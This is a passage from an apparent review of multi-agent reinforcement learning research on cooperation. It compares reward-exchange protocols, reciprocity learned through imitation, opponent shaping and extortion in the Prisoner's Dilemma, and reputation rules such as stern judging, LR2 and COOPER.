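| MATE | Slightly ahead of DRIVE in Harvest, slightly behind in four-agent Coin | Held up only in Harvest, under steady growth |
| LIO | Cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, less so in Coin | Held up in four-agent Coin but got worse elsewhere |
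| Inequity aversion | Failed in the Prisoner's Dilemma | No better than independent learning in Coin |

The settings explain much of this. When payoffs are ten times as large, cooperating reduces an agent's reward by 10, but LIO caps incentives at 3. MATE has the same problem because its token stays at 1 while the required minimum rises to 10.

But MATE also failed when rewards shrank, even though the token still met the condition. By the end of training, the minimum token size had fallen to about 0.02, so a token of 1 was more than fifty times as large as it needed to be. The "bribery" in Coin suggests that a token can be too large even when it meets the condition, because agents then have more to gain from the tokens than from the game.

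The result is weak evidence against inequity aversion in general, because the weights Altmann and colleagues used gave it little chance of success. They weighted the penalty for earning more than others at 0.05 and the penalty for earning less at 5, as Hughes and colleagues had suggested. These weights reduce a lone defector's payoff only from 0 to −0.15, still much better than the −1 for mutual cooperation, but reduce the lone cooperator's from −3 to −18. A weight above one third on earning more would have made it unprofitable to exploit a cooperator.

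DRIVE still works when rewards change because its differences grow and shrink with the rewards. Altmann and colleagues prove this for any change that multiplies all rewards by the same positive number or adds the same amount to each, provided the agents share the change. Suppose both agents cooperate, but A's rewards are in different units, so its −1 is recorded as −10. If both report, B's answer to A is 9 and A's answer to B is −9. A ends on 8 and B on −19, although neither has exploited the other. Phan and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for MATE, which would need some way to convert currencies if agents valued the same events differently.

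### Silence, lost replies and false reports

Both protocols assume that agents follow them, and an agent that ignores either one entirely faces the original payoffs again. Phan and colleagues tested what happens in MATE when one agent leaves the protocol, stops sending tokens, or ignores the replies. In four-agent Coin, cooperation fell in all three cases but stayed above the level of independent learners. In twelve-agent Harvest, where agents communicate only with those in view, the deviation made no difference. The Coin measures cover the whole group, so they don't show whether the deviating agent did better than the rest, and therefore whether self-interested agents would keep to the protocol.

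In Harvest, MATE's performance hardly changed when up to 40% of messages were lost, but it fell sharply at 80%. In Coin, where every agent communicates with every other, cooperation fell when only 10% of messages were lost.

Altmann and colleagues analyse deviations from DRIVE by argument rather than experiment. The most serious weakness is that DRIVE relies on a defector to report itself. If A defects and sends no report, it keeps its 0 and B stays on −3, as in the original game. They argue that a silent agent gains no stable advantage, because it gives up the benefits of the exchange. But when both agents cooperate, the reward differences are zero and a silent agent gives up nothing, so silence looks like the better choice for an agent that intends to defect.

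If A does report but B's reply goes missing, A again escapes the penalty. Larger groups are partly protected because another neighbour can answer in B's place, provided every agent has at least one neighbour that replies truthfully. This protection doesn't cover agents that defect and never report.

False replies are worse, because an agent can profit from them. Suppose both agents cooperate and A reports −1. B should answer 0, but it claims an average of −5 and answers −4. A ends with −5 and B with 3. The protocol doesn't limit how large a loss B can invent. Altmann and colleagues consider DRIVE no more vulnerable to such misreporting than other incentive methods. This is hard to accept in the case of MATE, where a false rejection leaves the other agent at most two tokens worse off and earns the liar nothing, and a false thank-you earns at most one token.

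### Designed reciprocity, learned cooperation

Agents using MATE and DRIVE learn to cooperate, but their reciprocity is designed. Phan and colleagues compare MATE with tit-for-tat because it starts by rewarding, retaliates against exploitation and then forgives, but they wrote these features into its rule. The agents have no action for thanking, refusing or retaliating, and they learn only which moves in the game bring the most reward after the adjustments. The bartering agents had more to learn, since they chose their own offers, but the environment guaranteed that each side handed over what it had offered.

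A reciprocating agent would stop cooperating with a partner that always defects. Under DRIVE, an agent facing such a partner does better to keep cooperating, because it gets 0 for cooperating and −2 for defecting, as long as the partner reports truthfully. The protocol responds to the defection in the agent's place, much as a contract does.

DRIVE also responds to how much agents earn, not to what they have done. This makes no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the agent that earns less is always the one that cooperated. It would matter in Clean Up, which neither team tested. When a harvester picks an apple and reports a reward of 1, a partner with an average of 0 responds with −1 and receives the harvester's reward, whether it has been cleaning the river or standing idle.

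## Reciprocity when no reward can be transferred

Agents that cannot give each other reward can still repay each other through their actions in the game. One agent might clean the river because another cleaned it earlier, and stop when the other stops. Learning agents have difficulty starting to reciprocate, because reciprocity benefits an agent only if its partner already practises it.

Some researchers build a motive to reciprocate into some of the agents. Others change what the agents experience in training, or how they learn, and let them discover reciprocity themselves.

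### Matching a leader's niceness

In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles and colleagues mixed two kinds of agent. *Innovators* learn only from their own environmental reward. *Imitators* also receive environmental reward, minus a penalty that grows with the square of the difference between their "niceness" and the innovator's, so they lose reward for being too generous as well as for being too selfish.

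In the simpler version, the researchers define niceness by hand. In Clean Up, it is the amount of waste an agent has removed. In Harvest, an agent's score for each apple it picks is the number of other apples nearby, up to three. Older actions count for less, and how fast they fade determines how quickly an imitator forgives.

In the more general version, each imitator learns a *niceness network*, which estimates how the innovator's actions affect the imitator's future reward. The network predicts that reward twice, once from the innovator's situation alone and once from both the situation and the action the innovator has just chosen. The niceness of the action is the second prediction minus the first.

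Suppose an innovator in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates half the time. Its cooperation raises the imitator's payoff by 2, so cooperating has a niceness of 1 and defecting −1, counting only the current round. The imitator applies the same network to its own actions, as if it were in the innovator's place. If the imitator defects while the innovator cooperates, their niceness values differ by 2 and the penalty is 4 before scaling.

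This change of perspective works only if both agents have the same options and payoffs. The network is also unreliable for actions the innovator rarely takes, so Eccles and colleagues added a second penalty for departing from the innovator's usual behavior. In Clean Up, this second penalty alone did no better than selfish learning. The niceness penalty alone helped, but not consistently.

Groups of one innovator and four imitators did far better in Clean Up than five selfish agents. In a typical episode, the innovator periodically went to the river and several imitators followed. In Harvest, the groups at first stripped the map of apples, as selfish agents do, and then recovered. Selfish agents picked their apples, on average, a tenth of the way through the episode, compared with halfway for an agent picking at a steady rate. Groups with imitators spread their picking out more than selfish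 agents did.

The innovator has no built-in concern for the others. It learns to clean because the imitators clean less when it stops. Eccles and colleagues put several copies of a trained innovator together without imitators and let them keep learning. Cleaning and collective return quickly fell, so cleaning had not become a lasting habit and depended on agents that reciprocated.

To check whether the imitators were responding to the innovator, the researchers trained a model to predict every agent's actions from recorded play in Clean Up, then measured how strongly each agent's behaviour influenced the predictions for the others. With hand-coded niceness, the innovator's influence on imitators was 0.97, against about 0.3 for other pairs. With learned niceness, it was 0.35, against about 0.2 for other pairs and 0.27 among selfish agents. The evidence for the learned version is therefore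 weaker. A more direct test would be to replace the innovator with an agent that never cleans and see whether the imitators stop cleaning.

Each imitator matches only the innovator, and no agent responds if an imitator stops cleaning. Eccles and colleagues describe the niceness network as encoding a social norm, but the arrangement looks more like following a leader than like a norm that the whole group upholds.

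In Coin, one imitator also made one innovator less selfish, but the pair cooperated less than an earlier program that switches between a fully cooperative policy and a selfish one, which achieved nearly perfect cooperation. Eccles and colleagues think that abrupt switching gives the partner a clearer signal. The agent in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) also switches between two such policies, but it learns both during play and needs only its own reward.

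The agent predicts how its partner will respond to each action. For the cooperative policy, it adds the outcome's value to itself and a weighted estimate of what the outcome would be worth to the agent in its partner's place. For the defecting policy, it subtracts that weighted estimate instead. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2, so the cooperative policy favours cooperation when the weight is above one half. The agent chooses between the two policies using a running score of its partner's conduct.

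A single agent of this kind led ordinary learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have defected. Morri and colleagues restrict the method to two players, because then only one agent could have caused a defection. The agent learns what counts as cooperating, but its designers set the rule for when it stops cooperating.

### Partners who might be friends

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, gives agents no motive to match anyone's behaviour. Instead, the agents train in a world where they are unsure whose interests they share. Each training episode starts with three random choices:

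1. **Teams.** The program divides the agents into teams, some of which have only one member.
2. **Shared reward.** Within each team, random weights determine how much of an agent's reward comes from its own earnings and how much from its teammates'.
3. **Uncertainty.** Each agent sees these weights with random errors added. The likely size of the errors differs between agents, and each agent knows only its own.

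After training, Baker tests the agents in the original game, where each keeps all of its own reward and gets none of anyone else's. The agents have this information. Rewards are shared only during training, so cooperation in the test can't come from a shared reward.

Cooperating in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma lowers an agent's own earnings by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. If the agent's reward is a fraction w of its own earnings plus 1 − w of its partner's, cooperating changes that reward by 2(1 − w) − w = 2 − 3w, which is positive when w is below two thirds. With Baker's random weights, three quarters of agents with a teammate meet this condition. Two agents share a team in half of all episodes, so an agent has an immediate reason to cooperate in about three episodes out of eight. As a result, agents meet both cooperative and selfish partners during training, whereas independent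 learners soon meet only defectors.

Uncertainty about their weights gives the agents a reason to pay attention to the difference, because an agent can treat its partner's cooperation as evidence that the two are on the same team. An agent that knows its weights exactly can decide what to do without watching its partner.

Each of Baker's payoffs is double the one in the running dilemma, plus 4. Agents trained only on their own reward ended up defecting against each other. Agents trained with random, uncertain reward sharing cooperated with each other in the original game, and they learned to do so sooner when the maximum uncertainty was higher. To test whether their cooperation was unconditional, Baker paired them with partners that always cooperated or always defected. The agents defected more often against the defectors.

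This reciprocity depended on how the agents were trained. When both agents saw the same errors, they never learned to reciprocate and ended in mutual defection. When they saw different errors of the same likely size, they cooperated but were easier to exploit. Reciprocity also never appeared when teammates shared reward almost equally and had no uncertainty. It was more stable when each agent had a 10% chance of using an earlier version of its own policy, which gave the others more varied partners.

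Baker then looked for indirect reciprocity in groups of three, where two agents at a time played a round and all three saw the result. In one test, an agent sat out until the last round, then played a partner that always cooperated or always defected. Agents trained with uncertainty usually treated the partner the way that partner had treated others, but selfish agents and those trained without uncertainty did not.

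In a harder test, agent A first built up a cooperative history with agent B. B then played against a constant defector, and finally A played against both. A should cooperate with B and defect against the defector, but B may have defected against the defector in the meantime, with good reason. Telling justified defection from unjustified defection is a central problem for reputation systems. A did favour B, by up to 60% in some runs, but far from perfectly, and only after training with many earlier versions of the policies.

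The same training also produced teams. In Prisoner's Buddy, each of five agents can choose a partner or sit out. Two agents that choose each other get 2 each. An agent whose choice is not returned loses 2, while the agent it chose gains 1. Selfish agents earned nothing because they stopped forming pairs. Baker's agents formed pairs that lasted for most of the episode, despite the temptation to leave a partner for someone new.

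Loyalty to a partner can harm a third agent. In a survival game with enough food for only two of three agents, one agent accounted for up to 90% of the deaths in an episode. The other two had learned to keep it away from the food. The pair still did worse than pairs trained as a fixed team.

Baker also reports high collective returns in Clean Up and Harvest, but the uncertainty made no difference in those games. These results are better evidence that shared rewards in training help agents find cooperative behaviour than that the agents reciprocate.

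### Mutual repair in a supply chain

Ordinary selfish learners can also come to reciprocate if the task makes them depend on one another in the right way. *Modelling Cooperation in Network Games with Spatio-Temporal Complexity* (Bakker, Everett and colleagues, 2021) places four agents along a supply chain. Each agent has its own processing centre and earns a reward of 1 for every item it processes. Items reach agent 1 first and move on to each later agent only after the previous one has processed them.

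Every time an agent processes an item, its centre has a 25% chance of breaking down. A repair takes two agents, one standing at the centre and the other on a nearby repair tile. The helper earns nothing for the repair and cannot process items while it is away from its own centre.

The agents learned from their own reward only. In a typical run, they learned to care for each other's centres in stages:

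- At first they learned to process items and sometimes helped with repairs. Agent 1 earned the most because it was nearest to the source.
- Agent 2 then learned to repair agent 1's centre, since no items reached agent 2 while that centre was broken.
- Agent 2 also learned that these repairs were useless to it while its own centre was broken. Agent 1 therefore had to repair agent 2's centre to keep receiving help, and learned to do so. Meanwhile, agent 4 began helping agent 3.
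- Finally, agent 3 learned to help agent 4 in return, and a substantial number of items reached the end of the chain.

The task thus builds in the half of reciprocity that independent learners usually fail to learn. Agent 2 benefits directly from the repair, so it doesn't need to expect a favour in return for helping agent 1. It also has an immediate reason to make its help conditional, because an agent that cannot process items has no use for more of them. Agent 1 only has to learn to respond to that condition.

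To test whether the help was conditional, Bakker and colleagues replaced agent 3 after training with an agent that had never learned to help, because it had trained where centres quickly repaired themselves. Agent 4 then stopped helping agent 3. This shows that agent 4's help depended on how agent 3 behaved. It doesn't show that agent 4 was retaliating, because once its own centre broke and stayed broken, agent 4 had nothing to gain from the items agent 3 could send it.

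Reciprocal care was easy to disrupt. When centres could repair themselves, agents returned each other's help less, and most of the remaining help went to agents nearer the source. Although self-repair improved the machinery, it did not significantly increase the group's reward. When agents always occupied the same position in the chain, they didn't learn to care for one another. Random positions gave each agent experience of several roles, including ones where helping benefited it directly.

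The shape of the network also determined who received care. The table gives rewards for three other layouts, averaged over eight runs and rounded to whole numbers.

| Path of the items | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to either 2, or 3 and then 4 | 126 | 4 | 56 | 49 |
| From 1 to 2, then to either 3 or 4 | 136 | 117 | 10 | 8 |
| From 1 to either 2 or 3, then to 4 | 119 | 31 | 31 | 17 |

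In the first layout, agents 3 and 4 need each other, but no agent has a strong reason to repair agent 2's centre. In the second, agents 1 and 2 maintain each other, and the two agents at the ends of the branches get little help. An agent's reward therefore depends on whether others need its cooperation, as well as on its willingness to cooperate. Bakker and colleagues do not expect these particular findings to hold in general.

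### Gifts for an unknown traveller

In the supply chain, each favour helps a nearby agent that can soon respond. A different task removes this immediate link between favour and response. Plains Indigenous nations in North America left surplus food, medicine and tools for later travellers at effigies called Manitokan. Givers did not expect any particular person to return the favour, but they could expect others to do the same.

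*Emergent Reciprocity Through Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Nguyen, Malenfant and Richards, 2025) simulates four agents moving about a 30 by 30 grid with a different type of berry in each quarter. Agents can drop berries near trees in the centre, where others can collect them. At the end of the episode, each agent gets a reward that grows exponentially with the number of different types it has collected, minus a small penalty for every step. If agents left surplus berries in the centre, they could all gather a varied collection without searching the whole map.

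The agents did not learn to do this. Over 7,000 episodes, they held on to their berries for longer, though this levelled off after about 3,000 episodes, and they almost stopped dropping them. They mostly collected what grew in their own quarter.

The result is a baseline for an environment still under development, and it doesn't show why the agents failed. An agent could raise its reward by walking to the other quarters alone, but these agents explored very little. They may not have discovered the value of variety, let alone the value of leaving berries for others. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the problem to credit assignment, because a reward at the end of the episode gives an agent little information about which earlier actions helped. It would be useful to keep the centre stocked with berries and test whether the agents learn to use it, and then whether they start to restock it.

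### Anticipating how a partner learns

Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2017, accounts for how an agent's behaviour changes what its partner learns. Agent A improves its policy against the policy its partner, B, will have after one more update, rather than against B's current policy.

For a small update, A changes its policy in proportion to

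(how A's payoff changes with A's policy) + η × (how A's payoff changes with B's policy) × (how B's incentive to change depends on A's policy),

where η is B's learning rate. An independent learner uses only the first term. The product in the second term resembles the look-ahead that LIO agents use to set payments, except that A influences B through its conduct.

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the second term is zero. A gains 2 from B's cooperation, but B loses 1 by cooperating whatever A does, so A's policy has no effect on B's incentive. LOLA agents therefore have no reason to cooperate in a single round.

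Repeated play gives A some influence over B. Let d again be how much more likely A is to cooperate after B cooperates than after B defects. B then gains 1.92d − 1 by cooperating, so cooperating is better for B once d passes 0.52. If A raises d by 0.1, B's gain rises by 0.192, and B's next update makes it cooperate more than it otherwise would. Since that benefits A, the second term pushes d upwards.

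Pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in most runs. Foerster and colleagues tested this by measuring how often each agent cooperated after each possible outcome of the previous round. If only B had cooperated, A would usually cooperate next and B would usually defect, as tit-for-tat prescribes. They also found that an agent gained by switching from independent learning to LOLA, but gained nothing further from a more elaborate version designed to exploit other LOLA agents.

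A LOLA agent needs its partner's policy or an estimate of it from observed actions. Its update treats the partner as an independent learner, which is wrong when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent acts as if it can shape the other without having to adapt in return. Later methods changed the update to make it more consistent or stable.

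Awareness of learning can also help where agents have no conflict of interest. In the shared-key task, Malenfant and Richards made ordinary policy-gradient agents succeed more reliably by adding a correction that accounts for each agent's own changing behaviour and doesn't need access to the partner's policy. Two versions of LOLA also solved the task, but their results varied more between runs. The correction has an informational advantage, however, because it requires the agent to know which part of its reward is shared.

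### How extortion works

A learning-aware agent can use its influence to get more than an equal share. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can force its gain over mutual defection to be a fixed multiple of its partner's. The following strategy does this for the payoffs used here.

| What happened in the last round | Chance that A cooperates next |
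|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 80% |
| Only A cooperated | 30% |
| Only B cooperated | 50% |
| Both defected | 0% |

If B always defects, A soon stops cooperating and both get −2. If B always cooperates, A cooperates in about 71% of rounds. A then averages −0.71 and B −1.57. Compared with mutual defection, A gains 1.29 and B gains 0.43, exactly a third as much. The ratio is the same whatever strategy B uses.

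This is *extortion*. B would do better if both always cooperated, but this strategy prevents that. B's best response is to always cooperate and accept the smaller share, so a learner that adjusts its behaviour to raise its own payoff will tend to do this.

Two agents that both use the strategy end in mutual defection, because each agent's gain would have to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. But if either agent keeps learning, it can improve on its payoff of −2 by cooperating more. This incentive could lead two extortioners out of mutual defection, although the calculation alone doesn't show that they will end up with equal shares.

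### Learning-aware agents in mixed groups

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, studied this process with agents that can observe a partner over many episodes while the partner learns. The learning-aware agent tries to maximise its total reward over all those episodes. This makes the partner's updates part of the environment that the agent learns to influence, so the agent doesn't need access to the partner's policy or update rule.

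A partner that learns independently usually plays a batch of games before it updates. One action by the learning-aware agent has little effect on that update, but the update affects every game in the next batch. The method of Meulemans and colleagues credits the action with its effects on all those games. When they trained the same network with an earlier method that gave too much weight to the current game, the agents fell back into defection.

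The learning-aware agents learned to extort independent learners. When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, they learned to cooperate. Agents also learned to cooperate if they trained from the start in a mixed group of learning-aware agents and independent learners. The independent learners made it rewarding to move away from constant defection, while the other learning-aware agents resisted extortion and made cooperation more rewarding.

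Learning-aware agents cooperated with each other only when independent learners were also present in training. Groups of learning-aware agents alone ended in mutual defection. In these groups, an agent no longer saw its partners improve their policies from one episode to the next, so it could not learn how its own behaviour affected them.

The trained agents had to infer the kind of partner they faced from its behaviour. They cooperated with other learning-aware agents but extorted independent learners, which shows that an agent able to reciprocate need not treat everyone fairly.

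Meulemans and colleagues explain LOLA's behavior in the same way. When LOLA looks only a few updates ahead, the partner it simulates learns but still resembles the real LOLA agent it faces. The simulated learning gives each agent an incentive to extort, and the resemblance makes each adapt to a partner that also extorts. When LOLA looks 20 updates ahead, the simulated partner changes so much that it no longer resembles the real one, and only the incentive to extort remains. Pairs of these agents did badly. A newly trained independent learner cooperated with one of them on unfair terms, so the LOLA agents had learned to extort rather than to defect unconditionally.

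The experiments also included a two-player version of Clean Up, where an agent can "zap" the other player to freeze it for a while. Learning-aware agents got independent learners to do more of the cleaning and zap less. These learners still earned more on average than against agents trained with the rival methods. When two learning-aware agents met, they shared the cleaning more equally and also zapped less. The results come from five runs, but they show that the effect extends beyond games with two labelled moves.

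### From diverse partners to cooperation

The 2024 method still needs partners that update between episodes and an agent that observes several episodes in a row. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) removes both requirements. Its agents have memory, so they can adapt to a partner within an episode without changing their network's weights, which is called *in-context learning*.

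Each episode is a Prisoner's Dilemma of 100 rounds, with 2 added to each payoff used here. A learning agent plays half of its episodes against another learning agent and half against simple partners with fixed, randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent is never told which kind of partner it has.

The researchers trained agents with two methods. One was a standard actor-critic method, which trains an estimate of future reward alongside the policy. The other, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), learns to predict actions, observations and rewards, simulates 15 rounds ahead, and favours actions with higher predicted rewards. Over ten runs with each method, agents in the mixed pool converged to cooperation with one another.

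Weis and colleagues explain this as a chain of three effects, which they also tested separately.

**Agents learn to adapt by training against diverse partners.** A PPI agent was first trained only against random simple partners. When it met a specific fixed strategy, it quickly moved towards the best response within the episode. Adapting is useful in a varied pool because no single plan works against every partner.

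**Adaptation makes an agent open to extortion.** A new agent was trained against one that had frozen weights but still adapted during each episode. The new agent learned to exploit this adaptation by steering its opponent towards unfair cooperation. The PPI extortioner earned about 0.9 per round, and its actor-critic counterpart earned about 1.25. On the scale used here, those payoffs are roughly −1.1 and −0.75, compared with −1 for mutual cooperation. The actor-critic extortioner therefore did better than it could have by cooperating fairly, while the PPI extortioner did slightly worse.

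**Mutual extortion can lead to cooperation.** Finally, they trained two extortioners against each other. Each still adapted within an episode, so each could push the other to cooperate more, and training reinforced that cooperation across episodes. The PPI pair became cooperative. Actor-critic pairs also moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they later fell back into defection.

In the mixed pool, an agent adapts within an episode, as an independent learner does over many episodes, while it learns through slower weight updates to influence partners that adapt. Before training had converged, learning agents tried to extort each other early in an episode and then cooperated more. The same agents mostly defected against simple partners that did not behave like tit-for-tat. This contrast is the clearest sign that their cooperation depended on the partner.

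Two ablations, in which the researchers removed part of the setup, led to mutual defection. In one, the researchers told agents at the start whether they faced another learner and, if not, exactly which fixed strategy they faced, so agents no longer had to infer this from their partner's behaviour. In the other, agents trained only against another learner. For PPI, the second ablation not only removed the other partners from the pool but also used random moves as the initial training data instead of games between simple partners.

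The ablations support the claim that agents need varied partners and a reason to infer what kind of partner they face, but they are weaker evidence that extortion is a necessary step. As Baker noted, an agent trained half the time against constant defectors and half the time against tit-for-tat would learn to follow its partner's lead. Agents in the mixed pool might have learned a similar rule from the simple partners and applied it to each other. The separate experiments and the behaviour early in episodes make extortion plausible, but training agents in a pool where they learn to adapt but cannot extort one another would better distinguish the two explanations.

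Weis and colleagues suggest that language models may be suited to this route to cooperation because they already adapt to context and train on varied material, but their experiments use small recurrent networks and one two-player game. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) tested deliberate shaping in language-model agents and found that it could guide a partner towards the better outcome in a Stag Hunt. Without shaping, 90% of runs ended with both agents choosing the safer, less rewarding option.

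## Reputation and public sanctions: from pairs to group norms

Tit-for-tat requires two agents to have a shared history. In a large population, agents often meet as strangers and may never meet again, so neither has anything to repay. They can still practise indirect reciprocity, as Baker's groups of three did to some extent, but they have to judge one another's past conduct by the same standard, because an agent can't know how to earn help if the others disagree about who deserves it.

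### A standard for judging strangers

Researchers usually study reputation with the donation game. A donor can give up an amount c so that a recipient gains a larger amount b. If the donor refuses, neither gets anything. In a single meeting, the donor does better by refusing. If both agents act as donors at once, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the one used so far corresponds to c = 1 and b = 2.

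After each meeting, an observer labels the donor good or bad according to a rule, and later partners can see the label. Researchers call such a rule a "social norm". "Reputation rule" is clearer here, because designers can impose a rule that the agents don't uphold as a norm. Smit and Santos (2024) list four common rules in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*.

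| What the donor did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Refused a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helped a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Refused a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |

Image scoring is a first-order rule, meaning it depends only on what the donor did. The other three are second-order rules because they also depend on the recipient's reputation.

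A small example shows why this matters. Let c = 1 and b = 5. Agent D has refused everyone and has a bad reputation. Agent A, which has a good reputation, meets D and must decide whether to help. In A's next meeting, A is the recipient, and the donor, B, helps only partners with good reputations. A's total payoff from the two meetings is:

| | A refuses D | A helps D |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 0 | 4 |
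| Simple standing | 5 | 4 |
| Stern judging | 5 | −1 |

Under image scoring, if agent A refuses to help a defector D, A gets a bad reputation and agent B then refuses to help A. A would have done better to help D, but if everyone helps D, D has no reason to stop defecting. Bad reputations also spread, because B gets one for refusing A. Simple standing removes the penalty for refusing a defector, and stern judging also penalises agents that help defectors.

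*The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that image scoring was unstable in earlier evolutionary models, where successful strategies spread through a population, while the other two rules in this table were stable. Stability means that cooperation can survive once established, but learning agents also have to establish it.

### Learning under a given rule

Even under a good rule, a good reputation brings no benefit if nobody acts on it. Let d be how much more likely other agents are, on average, to help a good partner than a bad one. If each decision determines an agent's reputation at its next meeting, a good reputation is worth about db. Helping a good partner then changes an agent's payoff by db − c under all four rules, so it raises the payoff only if d is above c/b.

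Across a large population, random starting habits average out, so d starts near zero and everyone learns to help less. Whether d then grows depends on the payoff from helping a bad partner, which is db − c under image scoring, −c under simple standing and −db − c under stern judging. Under image scoring, agents have the same incentive to help good and bad partners, so nothing pushes d upwards. Under simple standing, any small positive d makes help for bad partners decline faster than help for good ones, which raises d further. Stern judging doubles the difference in payoff between helping good and bad partners. The agents reach cooperation if d passes c/b before they stop helping altogether.

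Preliminary results from a doctoral project, reported in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026), fit this calculation. In the experiments, 500 Q-learners, which estimate how much reward each action leads to, played one-round Prisoner's Dilemmas with random partners. They learned to cooperate under stern judging and simple standing, but collapsed into mutual defection under image scoring and shunning. Under both successful rules, once enough agents helped only partners with good reputations, the rest quickly followed, and stern judging needed fewer such agents. Shunning probably fails because an agent that meets a bad partner gets a bad reputation whatever it does, so good reputations become rare.

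The earlier *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) reported much less encouraging results. It trained ten Q-learners with stern judging as a fixed rule for 10,000 episodes of 200 random encounters. Cooperation reached only about 40% when the benefit was ten times the cost. When the benefit was five times the cost, stern judging did hardly better than a useless rule, although evolutionary models predicted about 70% cooperation.

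Chiva Gil attributes the difference to the learning algorithm and to what the agents can observe. A Q-learner values an action partly by the state it leads to. If an agent can see its own reputation, as Chiva Gil's agents could, it can learn that a good reputation leads to more reward, and so value the help that earned it. Anastassacos and colleagues describe a learner's state as its opponent's reputation. An agent that sees only its opponent's reputation cannot connect the help it receives with the reputation it earned one meeting earlier.

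In Smit and Santos's learning rule, an agent that receives or is refused help attributes the result to its own most recent decision as a donor. This is usually correct, because that decision set its current reputation. A shorter paper on the same model, *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024), reports 50 runs, each training 50 such agents for 250,000 interactions with b = 10 and c = 1. Stern judging led to high cooperation.

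These agents also belonged to a majority of 45 or a minority of 5, and could take group membership into account. When stern judging applied to everyone, the two groups ended up with similar payoffs. When it applied only within groups and image scoring applied between them, the agents often learned to cooperate in a way that benefited only the majority. The longer paper by Smit and Santos covers all 256 pairs of rules for judging meetings within and between groups. Fewer of these pairs led to fair cooperation among learners than the stability analysis had suggested. In that analysis, a minority cannot sustain cooperation even among its own members if the majority defects, but a majority can cooperate despite a defecting minority.

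Lin and colleagues deal with the credit problem more generally. Their learner fits models of how its partners act and judge, then calculates how changing its own behaviour would affect everyone's reputations and, through them, its own reward. Its partners were a mixture of constant defectors and agents that gave more when both their own reputation and the recipient's were high. The learner earned 99% of the reward available under full cooperation, while standard methods learned to give almost nothing to anyone. It earned 79% when each pair met only once in each role, so that it could influence how partners treated it only through its reputation. But the partners' behaviour was fixed in these experiments, so the results do not show that a group of such learners could establish cooperation together.

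### Agreeing on a rule

If nobody supplies the rule, agents have to agree on which conduct earns which label and how to treat an agent with that label. "Good" and "bad" are just two symbols at first. Anastassacos and colleagues point out that agents also get no reward for judging others, so they have to learn to judge from the game's rewards alone.

Their agents managed this when some members of the population followed a fixed strategy and the learners received extra reward for how well their own strategy would do against itself. This "introspective" reward favours cooperation directly, because two copies of a cooperator each earn b − c, while two copies of a defector earn nothing.

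*Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Yao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Learning with Reputation Reward (LR2), a method in which each agent learns its own way of judging others. 400 agents are placed on a square grid, and each plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. Each agent has one network that decides whether to cooperate and another that gives each neighbour a reputation between 0 and 1. The reputation network learns from how its judgements change the neighbours' behaviour and the rewards the agent then gets from them, much as a LIO agent learns to give rewards. It is also penalised when its judgement of a neighbour differs from those of the other agents judging that neighbour.

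Reputation affects learning because the designers made reward depend on it. Part of an agent's reward is unchanged, and the rest scales with the agent's reputation. With an equal split, an agent with a reputation of 0 keeps half its reward. Ren and colleagues tested how much this contributes to cooperation by letting some agents see reputations that didn't affect their rewards. The table shows how often agents cooperated by the end of training, averaged over five runs, with the payoffs converted to costs and benefits.

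| Method | b = 1.1, c = 0.1 | b = 1.3, c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No reputation | 0% | 0% |
| Reputation visible only | 95% | 0% |
| Reputation also changes reward | 100% | 98% |

Agents can develop a working standard without changes to their rewards if they give up very little to cooperate, here an eleventh of the benefit. When they give up nearly a quarter of the benefit, they need the built-in penalty. Moderate pressure to agree helped, but in one of the harder games, cooperation was lowest when this pressure counted as much as reward.

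*Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that LR2's formula shrinks losses as well as gains when an agent's reputation is bad. When a defector exploits a cooperator, the cooperator's reward is −c, and it takes the full loss if its reputation is good but only part of it if its reputation is bad. No payoff is above zero in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, so a good reputation would only make an agent worse off.

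Song and colleagues' own method, COOPER, does not change the game rewards. Each agent assesses a partner by combining its neighbours' opinions with its own last two encounters with that partner, then uses the assessment to choose its action. The agent adjusts both the assessment and the action to earn more in the game. Training also includes a term that pulls each agent's opinions towards the average of its neighbours', so the designers still build in some conformity.

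In the donation game, COOPER agents in groups of ten cooperated more than LR2 agents and ordinary learners, averaged over six runs. The improvement was moderate in the coin-collecting game. Cooperation dropped markedly when Song and colleagues removed gossip, and never emerged when they removed the agents' own experience. A single COOPER agent could also start cooperation among agents programmed to defect unless their partner's reputation was high. It kept helping them until its reputation met their threshold, and its good opinion of them then led them to help one another.

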